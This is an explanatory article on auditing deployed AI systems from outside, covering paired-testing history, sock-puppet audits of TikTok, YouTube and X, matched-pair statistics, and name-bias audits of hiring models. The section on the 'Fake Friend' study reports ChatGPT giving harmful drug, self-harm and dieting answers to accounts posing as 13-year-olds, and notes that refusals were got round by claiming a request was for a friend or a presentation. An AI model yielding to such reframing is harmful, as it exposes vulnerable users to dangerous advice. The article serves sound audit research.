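# Auditing deployed AI systems from outside through their outputs over time

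## What is an outside audit of a deployed AI system?

In an outside audit of a deployed AI system, people who do not run the system test it systematically while it is in public use, without depending on its owner's cooperation. The auditors send inputs to the system, or collect outputs it has already given other people, and infer from the outputs how it treats its users. If they save the outputs and repeat the audit later, they can also check whether the system has changed. Researchers and journalists have audited search engines, advertising networks and hiring sites this way, and more recently chatbots. The method predates all of these products and began as a way to catch landlords and employers who treated black and white applicants differently. Much of its logic also applies to software.

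### From matched testers to software

*Audit Studies* (Gaddis, 2018) gives two reasons why discrimination is hard to study. People rarely admit to it once the law forbids it. Statistics on who got which house or job can suggest discrimination but not establish it, because any gap that remains after adjusting for income, schooling and so on may have a cause that nobody measured. An audit study is an experiment that avoids both problems by submitting inputs that differ in only one trait and comparing the treatment they receive.

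*What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?* (Oh and Yinger, 2015) describes the housing version, which starts with a random sample of advertised homes, usually from the main local newspaper. For each advertisement, the researchers send two trained testers, one white and one from a minority, with similar assigned incomes and households so that both qualify for the home. The testers contact the agent separately, ask the same things, and then write down what the agent told and showed them, without conferring. The agent must not know that either of them is a tester. One pair proves little, because the home may have been taken before the second tester asked about it. Over hundreds of pairs such accidents even out, and a gap that remains points to discrimination. It could also come from a difference between the testers that nobody thought to match, which is still a concern with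 this method.

Activists ran tests of this kind in the 1940s and 1950s. The earliest large published study that Gaddis knows of appeared in 1968. For that study, W. W. Daniel's team in England sent white English, white immigrant and black applicants to apply for the same homes, jobs and services. In 1969 two other British researchers used matched letters instead of actors to answer 128 job advertisements, taking care even over the handwriting. In 1977 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development used the in-person method nationally, running 3,264 tests across 40 metropolitan areas.

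Letters, and later e-mails, cost far less than testers, and the researcher can assign the sender's race at random by choosing a name. Oh and Yinger note that a letter captures only the first reply, not what happens at the viewing. Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021) describe a famous American example from 2004 in *Auditing Algorithms*, their survey of the field. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés, and those with white-sounding names drew 50% more calls to interview than those with black-sounding names.

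That study inspired Latanya Sweeney, a professor at Harvard, who had searched for her own name on Google and found an advertisement asking whether she had been arrested. She had not, and the firm behind the advertisement, which sells public records, had no arrest record for her. To find out whether this was a pattern, Sweeney (2013), in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, searched for 2,184 full names on both google.com and the news site Reuters.com in the autumn of 2012, clearing the browser's cookies before each search. On Reuters.com, 60% of the firm's advertisements beside black-identifying names contained the word "arrest", against 48% beside white-identifying names. The often-quoted "25% more likely" is the ratio of those two figures; the difference is 12 percentage points. The firm maintained that it had given Google the same wording for whole groups of surnames. The results don't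 show whether the firm was nonetheless targeting certain names or whether, as Metaxa and colleagues suggest, Google's software had several wordings to choose from and favoured whichever drew more clicks for each name.

The move to software also changed the target. A housing audit visits many landlords to estimate how common discrimination is, and no single landlord matters much. An audit of a search engine has one target, which belongs to a large company. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) expected such companies to resist in *Auditing Algorithms*, a conference paper with the same main title as the later survey. Metaxa and colleagues also distinguish audits from the tests companies run themselves. A company that shows two versions of a page to two groups of visitors is studying the visitors, whereas an auditor studies the system. And most software tests pass or fail case by case, while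 an audit finding appears only in aggregate, so no single advertisement in Sweeney's collection would have shown anything about race.

### Five designs

Sandvig and colleagues sorted the possible audits of online platforms into five designs, and later writers have mostly kept their list.

In a code audit, the researcher reads the program. Outsiders can seldom do this because companies guard their code as a trade secret, and Sandvig and colleagues doubted that reading it would settle much. If a program treats black users worse, that behaviour comes from the program and its data together, not from a line of code instructing it to do so. They give the example of Reddit, the discussion site, which had published part of its ranking code. Expert programmers still disagreed in public about what that code did, and some resorted to feeding data into it and looking at the output.

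A non-invasive user audit collects information from a platform's ordinary users without testing the platform directly. Users either answer a questionnaire or share what the system showed them. Questionnaires depend on memory and candour, and Sandvig and colleagues cite survey research in which the error rate reached 50% when people's answers were compared with what they had actually done. Saved pages or a browser plug-in avoid this problem by recording what users saw, and auditors now call it data donation when users voluntarily share such records. Neither method shows what causes differences between users' results. If poorer users get worse search results, the platform may be sorting them by income, or they may be typing different searches.

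A scraping audit sends repeated automated requests to a system and records the replies. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used one to count Netflix's 76,897 micro-genres of film. Because the script doesn't imitate a user, the audit shows what the system contains or will return, which is not necessarily what any particular user sees.

An auditor can use a sock puppet, which is an invented account or scripted user, to see what the system offers to a particular kind of user. This method is the closest to the classic audit study because the researcher decides which trait will differ. The researcher can also pick traits that real people dislike discussing, such as poverty or HIV status. However, the method involves deception, and enough false accounts might disturb the system under study.

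A crowdsourced audit uses people instead of scripts. Paid workers or volunteers carry out set tasks on the platform and send back the results. The practical drawback is cost, but Sandvig and colleagues thought this the most promising of the five, largely because they read American law and the platforms' own rules as much stricter on automated users than on hired people, a distinction they found absurd.

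Scraping, sock-puppet and crowdsourced audits use only outputs. A user audit does too if people hand over saved screens or histories, but a questionnaire also draws on their recollections. Only the code audit requires something from inside the company. An auditor who works from outputs has black-box access, which means they can only send inputs and see outputs. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) places academic researchers and civil-society groups at this level, while a company's own staff can inspect the whole system and regulators may see some or all of it.

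The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) adds a sixth method by separating API audits from scraping. The separation matters a good deal for chatbots, because what an auditor finds through an API may not hold for the consumer app. An API is the paid connection through which software, rather than a person, queries a model, and an endpoint is one named model served by one provider through an API. A script can send thousands of questions to an endpoint overnight and store every reply in tidy form, but it often bypasses much of what surrounds the model in the app.

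### The parts of a deployed system

A deployed system is everything that produces what a user sees, including the model and the software around it. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together. The product first attaches instructions that the company wrote and the user never sees, which may cover tone, forbidden subjects and when to recommend a doctor. Routing software may then pick one of several models, perhaps a faster, cheaper one or a slower, better one. The chosen model may call a search tool, in which case the answer depends partly on what is on the web at the time. Filters check the question, the draft answer or both, and can replace the answer with a refusal. Finally, the interface may display the sources or add a warning.

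Most testing before release covers little besides the model. Vadlamani and colleagues object that modern systems rarely consist of a single model, so a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) gives only a narrow view of the whole system. They add that users do things nobody planned for, as when Microsoft put the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and users soon coaxed it into posting abuse.

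A sound test before release can still go out of date, because it covers only one configuration at one time. The company can later rewrite the hidden instructions, tighten a filter, route more questions to a cheaper model or switch search providers, all without retraining the model or changing the product's name.

Even an unchanged product does not always give the same answer. Language models usually pick each word partly by chance, so the same question can get two different replies a minute apart. The product's answers may also depend on the user's location, language, subscription or earlier conversations. If two friends compare screenshots and find that the chatbot told them different things about the medicines, they cannot tell from the screenshots alone whether the product changed, it treats the two of them differently, or the difference is due to chance.

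Past behaviour is harder still to study. Questioning a chatbot in December will not show how it answered in March. Metaxa and colleagues made this point about search engines and social media feeds, which change constantly, often without notice, and with no record of what people saw. An old model may remain available through an API, but without the instructions, filters and search results that were used with it in March. Anyone without the company's own logs can study the March answers only if someone saved them at the time.

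### Asking again, and what makes the answers usable

Stanford HAI's *Using Algorithm Audits to Understand AI* (2022), a policy brief from the university's institute for human-centred AI, recommends asking the same things repeatedly so that an audit does not capture just one moment. The auditor writes a prompt panel, which is a fixed set of questions to use in every round. One complete round of data collection with the same panel, or the same accounts, is a wave. Drift is a change over time in how the system answers the same inputs.

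Housing researchers also repeated their studies in waves, at very long intervals. The US housing department followed its 1977 study with others in 1989, 2000 and 2012. Drawing on such studies, Oh and Yinger reported that some kinds of discrimination appeared to have declined while others, such as steering black and Hispanic buyers towards minority neighbourhoods, appeared to have grown. But the testers asked agents about a general type of home in 1977 and about a particular advertised home in 1989, so a difference between those two years could come from the agents or from the question. A fixed panel is meant to remove this ambiguity.

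The value of evidence from an outside audit depends partly on coverage, access and sampling frequency, which Sweeney's study illustrates. Coverage is the share of a system's users, settings and uses that the sample represents. Sweeney's sample included more than two thousand names, but only two websites and one kind of search. Access is what the auditor can reach, and on what terms. Sweeney needed little more than a browser, while the auditor of a chatbot may need accounts, a subscription or the provider's permission. Sampling frequency is how often the auditor returns to the system. Sweeney searched each name once per site within a single month, which was enough to establish a disparity in the autumn of 2012 but not to show when it began or ended.

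She did best on retention, which means keeping outputs and the details needed to interpret or recheck them. She saved the pages with all their advertisements, including those from the firm's competitors, so she could check that no competitor used the word "arrest". She could also report the names that broke her own pattern, such as "Dustin", which parents give mostly to white babies but which drew the arrest wording 81% of the time on Reuters.com.

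## How does a sock-puppet audit work?

A sock-puppet audit applies the method of the housing test to software, using matched accounts instead of matched testers. Accounts are in some ways better testers than people, because an auditor can match them almost exactly and run hundreds at once. But a new account has no history, and the software that picks a user's next video or post (a recommender system) relies largely on what the user did before. So the auditor usually has to build a history for each account before there is anything to compare.

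### Building the accounts

The auditor starts by choosing the trait. The auditor can declare some traits, such as age, and the platform can infer others, such as location from the internet address. But the platform can learn political leaning only from what the account watches, likes or follows, so the auditor has to act it out.

Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, ran a sock-puppet audit for 27 weeks of the presidential campaign. Each week they created 21 TikTok accounts with common American names and ages between 22 and 24, and gave 18 of them a political history. A Democratic account watched up to 50 recent videos from each of eight channels that supported the Democrats, for a minute per video. A Republican account did the same with Republican channels. The researchers matched the channels across parties by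 followers and likes so that neither side's accounts trained on more popular material. The other three accounts skipped the training and represented people with no particular interest in politics. The accounts then spent six days on the For You page, the feed that TikTok's recommender fills, watching each video for up to ten seconds.

The researchers needed a good deal of equipment to keep everything else the same. TikTok reads a user's location from both the phone's GPS and its network address, so they gave each account a separate phone of the same model and set both signals to a single place in New York, Texas or Georgia before installing the app. They ran Democratic and Republican accounts in the same weeks because a big news story can change everybody's feed overnight.

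Of 567 runs, 323 were usable. TikTok suspended some accounts, and the Texas phones lost their connection for part of the summer while nobody was there to fix them. An account that stopped early is a poor match for one that ran to the end, because a feed changes over the week (political videos spiked after the training and then tailed off). Ibrahim and colleagues therefore paired accounts and counted only as many recommendations for each as the one that stopped sooner had received. They also dropped pairs in which either account had watched fewer than 150 videos. They had set that threshold at 500 before the study but lowered it when the accounts watched fewer videos than expected.

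Three language models then classified the videos by majority vote, using transcripts, which were available for only about 23% of the unique videos. Republican accounts received about 11.5% more material favouring their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more material from the other side than Republican accounts did, and most of it attacked Democrats. As with unmatched testers, the accounts differed in more than party. Eight of the 12 Democratic training channels belonged to office holders, while the Republican ones leaned towards independent creators. If TikTok groups users by the kind of creator they watch, some of the gap comes from this difference rather than from party.

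### Twins and the noise floor

Two identical accounts rarely see identical pages. Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, identified several reasons for this in search engines. The index of web pages changes constantly, data centres hold slightly different copies of it, and the company may be testing a new ranking on some users. An auditor who compares one treated account with one control can mistake any of these effects for discrimination.

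To test whether Google treated men and women differently, researchers created four accounts: one male, one female, one "other", and a second female account set up exactly like the first. All four made the same 120 searches every day for 30 days. Any difference between the two female accounts' results had to be noise, so only a larger difference could count as an effect of gender.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a video site treats 16-year-olds differently from 30-year-olds. She creates two identical accounts aged 30 and one aged 16, gives all three the same history, and opens their home pages at the same moment each day for a month. The twins' pages differ in 20% of items. The 16-year-old's page differs from a 30-year-old's in 35%. Age cannot explain the first figure, because the twins have the same age, so she subtracts it:

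35% − 20% = 15 percentage points attributable to age.

Without the twin she would have reported 35%, more than double the 15 points left after subtraction. The subtraction may remove slightly too much. If noise would have changed 20 items in every 100 regardless, age could affect only the other 80, and 15 out of 80 is about 19%. The subtraction can also remove too little. If the twins share a phone model and the 16-year-old's account runs on a different one, the 15 points include any effect of the phone.

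The size of the noise depends on what the auditor counts as a difference. Hannák and colleagues used two measures, the Jaccard index and Kendall's tau. The Jaccard index ignores order. It is the number of results that two lists share, divided by the number of distinct results in both together. Two lists of ten with nine results in common score 9/11, or 0.82. Kendall's tau measures agreement in order. It is the number of pairs of results that both lists rank the same way, minus the number they rank in opposite ways, divided by the total number of pairs. In one pilot, two identical browsers scored 0.998 on the Jaccard index and 0.88 on Kendall's tau. They got practically the same links, with about three of the 45 possible pairs swapped. An auditor who treated every swap as meaningful would have mistaken this noise for personalisation.

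The same comparison works when one side is a real person. The researchers recruited 200 Google users and 100 Bing users, and each time one of them searched, they ran the same search from two fresh accounts. Differences between the two fresh accounts measured the noise. Beyond that noise, personalisation explained differences in 11.7% of results on Google and 15.8% on Bing. The team then used puppets to look for the cause. Being logged in and location had effects larger than the noise, but gender, age, browser and search history did not. These measurements date from 2012 and 2013, and both search engines have changed since, but a twin account is still the simplest protection against a false finding.

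### Carry-over and the platform's own experiments

A puppet's earlier activity can affect a later measurement. Hannák and colleagues searched Google from a Boston address for "hawaii" and immediately afterwards for the clothing shop Urban Outfitters, and got the shop's branches in Hawaii as well as Boston. To see how long this effect lasted, they ran two browsers side by side, one searching for "test" and then "touring", and the other only for "touring". With less than ten minutes between searches, the two lists for "touring" shared only about seven results in ten, because Google had apparently treated "test" and "touring" as a search for the Turing test. After ten minutes the effect disappeared, so the team waited eleven minutes between searches from then on.

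Preventing leakage from one run to the next requires stronger measures. Ibrahim's team opened new accounts every week and reset the phones to factory settings. Auditors who reuse accounts have to erase the history and then check that the first recommendations show no trace of it. Chatbots that remember earlier conversations pose the same problem.

The software that runs the puppet can also send the platform unintended signals. *Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026), from KInIT, a Slovak research institute that audits TikTok and YouTube, points out that many short videos last only 10 to 15 seconds. If the software takes several seconds to decide whether a video fits the puppet's interests, TikTok may count the delay as interest and recommend more of the videos the puppet was meant to skip.

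The platform's experiments are harder to exclude, because outsiders seldom know about them. Suppose a company is testing a new ranking on a tenth of its accounts, including the auditor's 16-year-old account but neither of the 30-year-old ones. The two adult feeds will match, the teenager's will differ, and the auditor will attribute the difference to age. Another month of data from the same three accounts may not help, since an account can stay in its test group the whole time. Adding accounts does help, because with twenty teenagers and twenty adults, the test group should include some of each. If the company runs the experiment only on teenagers, the difference in treatment is real, though it may end when the experiment does.

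### Two audits of YouTube

Sock puppets are best known for testing whether YouTube leads viewers step by step towards extreme politics. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues trained 100,000 puppets for *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023). They first scored each video's political slant using the Twitter accounts followed by people who had shared it. If those people followed L well-known figures on the left and R on the right, the slant was (R − L)/(R + L), which ranges from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right). For example, thirty right-wing figures and ten left-wing ones would give +0.5.

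Each puppet watched 100 videos for 30 seconds each, all from one of five bands of this scale. The researchers then recorded its home page and had it follow the "up next" recommendation 20 times in a row. The home pages clearly reflected the training. The first recommendation was also very left for 58% of the very-left puppets, and very right for 65.5% of the very-right ones. The drift towards extremes over the 20 steps was tiny by comparison. The average slant of the videos that matched the puppet's politics went from +0.77 to +0.79 on the far right and from −0.75 to −0.79 on the far left.

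A separate count, using existing lists of conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic channels, reflects worse on YouTube. Such channels made up only 1.2% of recommendations at the first step and 2.5% at the tenth, but 36% of the puppets encountered at least one, though none had watched such a channel in training. Haroon's team also concluded that the system leaned right. *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, an audit with 360 bots, found the opposite, which suggests that the direction of the lean may depend a good deal on how auditors train their puppets and label the videos.

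Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, thought audits of this kind left out the most important comparison, between where the recommendations lead and where the viewer would have gone without them. A puppet that follows every recommendation can show only the first. For example, a devoted viewer of far-right channels might get a far-right feed that is still milder than what he picks for himself.

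So they started from real people. A market-research panel had recorded the desktop browsing of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022, and the researchers drew viewing histories of 120 videos from it. For each history they ran four bots. All four watched the first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same evidence about each of them. Then they split up. One went on watching what the real person had watched next. The second always took the top "up next" video, the third picked at random from the sidebar, and the fourth picked at random from the home page. The estimate of the user's own contribution is a subtraction:

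user's preference = partisanship of the user's path − partisanship of the algorithm's path.

If the person's own path averaged 0.15 on the partisan scale and the "up next" path 0.05, the person's choices would account for the extra 0.10. A negative difference would have meant that YouTube's recommendations led viewers to more partisan videos than they chose themselves.

Across 125 histories, the result was positive under all three rules. It was small for centrist viewers and largest for the heaviest consumers of far-right videos, who on average would have seen milder material if they had let YouTube choose. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to watching a centrist viewer's videos. Far-right recommendations nearly disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lasted longer on the home page.

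This finding and Haroon's can both be right, because the studies made different comparisons. Haroon's team compared puppets of different leanings with one another and found that YouTube gave partisans partisan material, whereas Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared each partisan's feed with that partisan's own viewing. The second design also has limitations. The real viewers saw YouTube's recommendations while choosing what to watch, so their "preference" already includes some response to the recommender. The experiment therefore compares a person using YouTube with YouTube running by itself, and nobody observed the person without YouTube's suggestions. Another limitation is that the bots went through months of viewing in two or three days.

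Both audits are now dated. Hosseinmardi's team ran its bots in early 2023 and limited its conclusions to YouTube after a 2019 algorithm change, and Haroon's data are older still. The lasting contribution is the idea of giving several bots the same history and then having them behave differently.

### Puppets run by AI agents

A replayed history is realistic but fixed, so the bot cannot react to anything new that the platform offers. Auditors can instead use a language model to guide the bot's reactions, as Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) did in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*. Each of their 68 accounts had an assigned interest, such as vaccines or US politics, and most also had an assigned side. On the first day, an account searched for its topic and watched matching videos. For the next 9 to 15 days, it scrolled the For You page while GPT-4.1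 used each video's description and transcript to classify whether it fitted. The account watched fitting videos to the end, liked and bookmarked them, and skipped the rest. On 350 videos that the researchers had labelled by hand, the model classified the topic correctly at least 95% of the time and the side at least 90% of the time. The accounts interested in US politics drifted towards left-leaning videos. Ibrahim's team had measured the opposite tilt a year earlier with a different design.

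Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, used GPT-4o to automate the accounts' decisions as well. They ran 1,120 accounts on X (formerly Twitter) from 5 to 28 November 2024. For each post, the model could like it, follow the author, read the replies or move on.

The agents played 14 invented people. To build each persona, the researchers drew an age, gender, race and city from US census proportions, adjusting the ages to match those of social media users, and then an education typical of such a person. They also drew one of the Pew Research Center's nine political types, which range from "Faith and Flag Conservatives" to "Progressive Left", in proportion to how common it is at that age and gender. They wrote each persona up as a fixed set of instructions to GPT-4o.

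Each persona ran 80 accounts. Twenty showed X the persona's true details. Twenty showed a different age, twenty a name suggesting a different gender, and twenty an internet address in another place. The instructions to the agent stayed the same throughout, so an account that told X it belonged to a 55-year-old might still behave like the 25-year-old in its script. Older puppets generally changed both at once: the "older user" declared a higher age and also watched what the auditor supposed older people watch, and nobody could tell which of the two the platform had responded to. Morosini and colleagues write the quantity they want as

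Δ = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π],

where Y is some feature of the feed, such as the share of toxic posts, s₀ and s₁ are the two versions of what the platform can see (age 25 and age 55, say), and π is the behaviour, which is the same on both sides. E stands for the average over many accounts.

This is also why the agent's own bias cancels out in the comparison. GPT-4o may well like angry posts more often than a real person of that type would, and X will then serve more of them. Suppose this adds three percentage points of toxic posts to the feed of every account the persona runs. If the feed would otherwise have held 5% toxic posts at age 25 and 7% at age 55, the auditor sees 8% and 10%. Both figures are wrong, but the difference is still two points. The bias cancels out fully only if it adds the same amount to both feeds. If X reacts more strongly when an older account likes an angry post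 than when a younger one does, part of the bias remains in the difference.

Every account split its time between two feeds: For You, which X's algorithm ranks, and Following, which lists posts from followed accounts with the newest first. Toxic posts were 39% more common in For You than in Following, and right-leaning posts were 23% more common, while left-leaning posts showed no clear change. Toxic posts made up only 3.9% of the Following feed, so the absolute increase was small. For left-leaning personas, For You had 80% more toxic posts, but for right-leaning personas it had no detectable increase. The agent's bias cancels less completely here because GPT-4o's likes helped train the For You feed that the researchers were measuring.

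Changing the visible age, gender or location had almost no effect on average, and none of the 18 average effects remained significant after correction for the number of tests. But when the researchers analyzed each persona separately, 26 of 252 effects passed the usual 5% threshold, where chance alone would produce about 13, and joint tests on all six outcomes rejected the hypothesis that the changes had no effect. Apparently the same change of age or address pushed some personas' feeds one way and others' the opposite way, so the effects nearly cancelled out in the average. With only 20 accounts in each group, the researchers call this part exploratory, and it doesn't reliably show which kinds of users X treats differently. It does give auditors a reason to doubt that an average near zero means no effect on individual personas.

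Morosini's agents liked content and followed accounts but posted nothing. This limits the disturbance that Sandvig and colleagues feared false accounts would cause, but doesn't remove it, because the recommender also takes likes as input.

### Posing as a teenager to a chatbot

A sock puppet for testing a chatbot consists of an account and a list of prompts, since there is no feed to scroll. The most widely reported test of this kind is *Fake Friend* (2025) by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning non-profit. The Center opened free ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds: one depressed, one fixated on losing weight and one curious about alcohol and drugs. Researchers wrote 20 prompts for each and used them in recorded conversations of up to two hours, adding questions when ChatGPT suggested a way to continue. They labelled an answer harmful if it could lead to injury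 or unsafe behaviour. Two of the accounts received a harmful answer within two minutes of registration, and the third received one within 20 minutes. When ChatGPT refused a request, researchers could get an answer by saying the request was for a friend or a presentation.

The most widely quoted figure came from a different test. The researchers sent each of the 60 prompts to OpenAI's API 20 times, labelled all 1,200 responses by hand, and judged 638 of them (53%) harmful. These requests didn't go through the teenagers' accounts, so any protection the consumer app gave a registered 13-year-old didn't apply. The model also had no indication that the user was a child unless the prompt mentioned an age, as at least one did. The 53% therefore describes one model's answers to 60 prompts. The 20 repeats show how consistently the model answered each prompt, but they don't make the 1,200 responses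 separate pieces of evidence, because the researchers chose only 60 prompts.

OpenAI replied that it trains ChatGPT to encourage people who mention self-harm to contact a professional or someone they trust, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. The chatbot often gave out crisis numbers, which is compatible with the Center's finding because one answer can contain both a helpline and dangerous information. The accounts used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced several times, so the results are weak evidence about ChatGPT now.

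A larger test a year later suggests how much results can differ between an API and a consumer app. The *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026), from Canada's Media Ecosystem Observatory, tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude both as consumer products and through their APIs, and Meta AI only as a consumer product. It took its categories of harm from a Canadian bill, and its English and French prompts included 420 attacks that built up over several steps. The share of harmful responses ranged from under 2% on the most resistant API system to roughly two-thirds on the most permissive consumer product. Those two systems may belong to different companies, so part of the gap may come from differences between the companies and not between the API and the app.

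*Fake Friend* also had no matching adult account for comparison. If an account registered to a 30-year-old had received the same answers, the problem would be that ChatGPT ignored age. If the adult had received worse answers, some protection for minors was working, though not well enough. The Center's conversations were enough for its own question, which was whether a child could get such answers, but an auditor needs matched accounts to learn whether a system treats children differently. KInIT used them to study advertising on TikTok, pairing minor and adult accounts that shared the same interests. European law forbids advertising to minors on the basis of profiling, and TikTok seemed to comply in clearly labelled adverts. However, influencers' promotions closely matched the minors' interests, most of all when the influencer hadn't disclosed that they were promotions.

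### Do puppets behave like people?

The usual objection to sock-puppet audits is that no real person behaves like a puppet. In *Auditing TikTok’s Recommender System with Sock Puppets*, Aarne (2022) gives an example from a *Wall Street Journal* investigation. The newspaper's puppet watched videos tagged with words like "sad" or "depression" twice and everything else once. After 36 minutes and 224 videos, 93% of what TikTok showed it was about depression. Few people, even unhappy ones, care about only one thing. Aarne adds that modern recommenders can respond quite disproportionately to unusual input, so a result from an unusual user may not apply even roughly to ordinary ones. Haroon's team conceded a similar point about its puppets, which followed every recommendation.

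One option is for the puppet to copy real people's behaviour, as Hosseinmardi's team did. Morosini's team argued that a puppet doesn't have to resemble a person closely, as long as it behaves the same way on both sides of the comparison and realistically enough for the platform to personalise its feed. That argument is persuasive for a question such as "does X respond to a user's stated age?" but much weaker for "how much toxic content do people see on X?", because the answer to the second depends on what real people click.

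An auditor can check whether the puppets behave realistically enough. In Ibrahim's audit, the trained accounts received more material from their own side than the untrained ones did, so the training had evidently affected TikTok's recommendations. When the check fails, the result is hard to interpret. Aarne found almost no personalisation on TikTok and thought it most likely that the company had changed its system after the newspaper's report. But a feed may also fail to reflect a puppet's interests because the platform has detected the puppet. Most platforms try to keep such accounts out, and tighter bot detection ended Ibrahim's data collection on 11 November 2024.

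A survey of real users provides a separate check on the audit. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 1,008 American TikTok users how their feeds had changed over the past year. Republicans were more likely to report a rise in Republican content than Democrats were to report a rise in Democratic content. This matches the direction of the audit's result but doesn't confirm its size. The survey also relies on memory, and 55% of the sample was Republican.

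A puppet can't show whether a slanted feed changes anyone's mind, so questions like that need human participants from the start. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* describes a 2025 experiment in which volunteers chose what to watch from either slanted or balanced YouTube recommendations. The slanted recommendations did little to polarise them in the short term. Puppets also tend to be new accounts, so they lack the years of activity or months of remembered conversation that a platform or chatbot may hold on a real user.

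For chatbots, how much the objection matters depends on the claim. A depressed 13-year-old is unlikely to ask 20 prepared questions in one sitting, but that hardly matters if the claim is that ChatGPT would answer them. It matters a great deal if someone reads the 53% as the share of teenagers' conversations that turn dangerous, because estimating that share requires knowing what teenagers ask.

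## How do matched inputs reveal unequal treatment?

Some systems judge a single document rather than a user with a history, and testing them takes less work than running sock puppets. To check whether a résumé screener treats black and white applicants alike, an auditor can submit two résumés that differ only in the name. The same method works for questions to a chatbot or complaints to a help desk, and the auditor can vary the dialect or a stated identity ("I am a 60-year-old woman") instead of the name.

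### The average difference within pairs

The auditor estimates the average difference in outcome within pairs:

gap = average of (outcome of version A − outcome of version B).

The outcome can be a score, a recommended salary, or a yes-or-no result, such as 1 for an interview and 0 for a rejection. With yes-or-no outcomes, most pairs add nothing to the sum, because the difference is 0 when both versions succeed or both fail. If only A succeeds in b of the n pairs and only B succeeds in c, the gap is (b − c)/n.

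Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 matched pairs. In 60 of them only version A gets an interview, and in 30 only version B does. The gap is 30/1,000, or 3 percentage points. To see whether chance could explain it, she supposes that the name makes no difference. Each of the 90 split pairs would then be like a coin toss, and in 90 tosses the difference between heads and tails has a standard deviation of √90, or about 9.5. Her difference of 30 is about 3.2 standard deviations from zero:

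z = (b − c)/√(b + c) = 30/√90 ≈ 3.2.

Chance alone would produce a difference this large, in either direction, about once in 600 such audits, according to McNemar's test. Some versions of the test subtract 1 from the difference first, which gives 3.1 here.

If she had instead used two separate groups, 1,000 résumés with A names and a different 1,000 with B names, and 51.5% and 48.5% of them had succeeded, the gap would still be 3 points. But z would fall to about 1.3, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance nearly one time in five, because the résumés would differ in quality as well as in name and one group might happen to contain better ones. To get back to a z of 3.2, she would need about 5,500 résumés in each group, or 11,000 queries instead of 2,000. Pairing requires fewer queries because the two résumés in a pair usually get the same answer. If a system answered so erratically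 that paired résumés agreed no more often than unrelated ones, pairing would not reduce the number of queries needed.

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) used real applications for teaching jobs in a large school district. According to Wharton's article *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, the usual measure, the adverse impact ratio (one group's selection rate divided by another's), was too imprecise to support strong conclusions. The team therefore changed only the names and pronouns on the same applications. Sweeney's study of arrest advertisements had to compare separate groups of names, because a search for a name contains nothing else to hold constant.

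### Which way do hiring models lean?

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) sent 24,024 matched pairs to each of 14 language models through APIs. They took 6,006 real American job postings, wrote four pairs of invented candidates for each, and told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer only yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview. The two candidates in a pair had the same schooling, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively black one. Because pairs that share a posting are not independent, the researchers calculated their margins of error by resampling whole postings.

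GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the black candidate in 443, a gap of 2.1 points in favour of white names. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured black names by 0.4 to 3 points, though two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear gap.

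A name can often change a model's answer even when there is no clear overall gap between groups. GPT-oss-120b chose only the white candidate in 1,382 pairs and only the black candidate in 1,421. These counts nearly cancel out, but the two candidates got different answers in 12% of pairs, even though the model said yes only 13% of the time. Some of this may be noise, since a model can answer the same question differently even at its least random setting. Submitting identical résumés twice, like the twin accounts in a sock-puppet audit, would show how much is noise. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in nearly a million résumé summaries. The facts in the summaries stayed largely stable, but names affected the most extreme praise and criticism, which led to instability in both directions in simulated hiring.

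Other studies have found different results from Gao and colleagues, even for GPT-3.5. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) describes an experiment in which five models scored about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored women about 0.45 points higher than men, whereas in Gao's audit it invited men 1.9 percentage points more often than women. In the same experiment, black men scored 0.3 points lower than white men, but black women scored nearly 0.4 points higher than white men. The researchers randomised the résumés instead of matching them in strict pairs, asked for a score instead of a decision, and may have used a different version of the model, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the conflicting results.

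The direction of the bias may also depend on the task. *What's in a Name?* (2024) asked models for advice involving a named person. GPT-4 suggested much lower opening offers when the seller of an item had a name more common among women or black people, as Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues recount in *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2025). In hiring, Gaebler's team found that models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. In the 2025 version of their study, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, they guessed that developers' attempts to correct bias had caused this.

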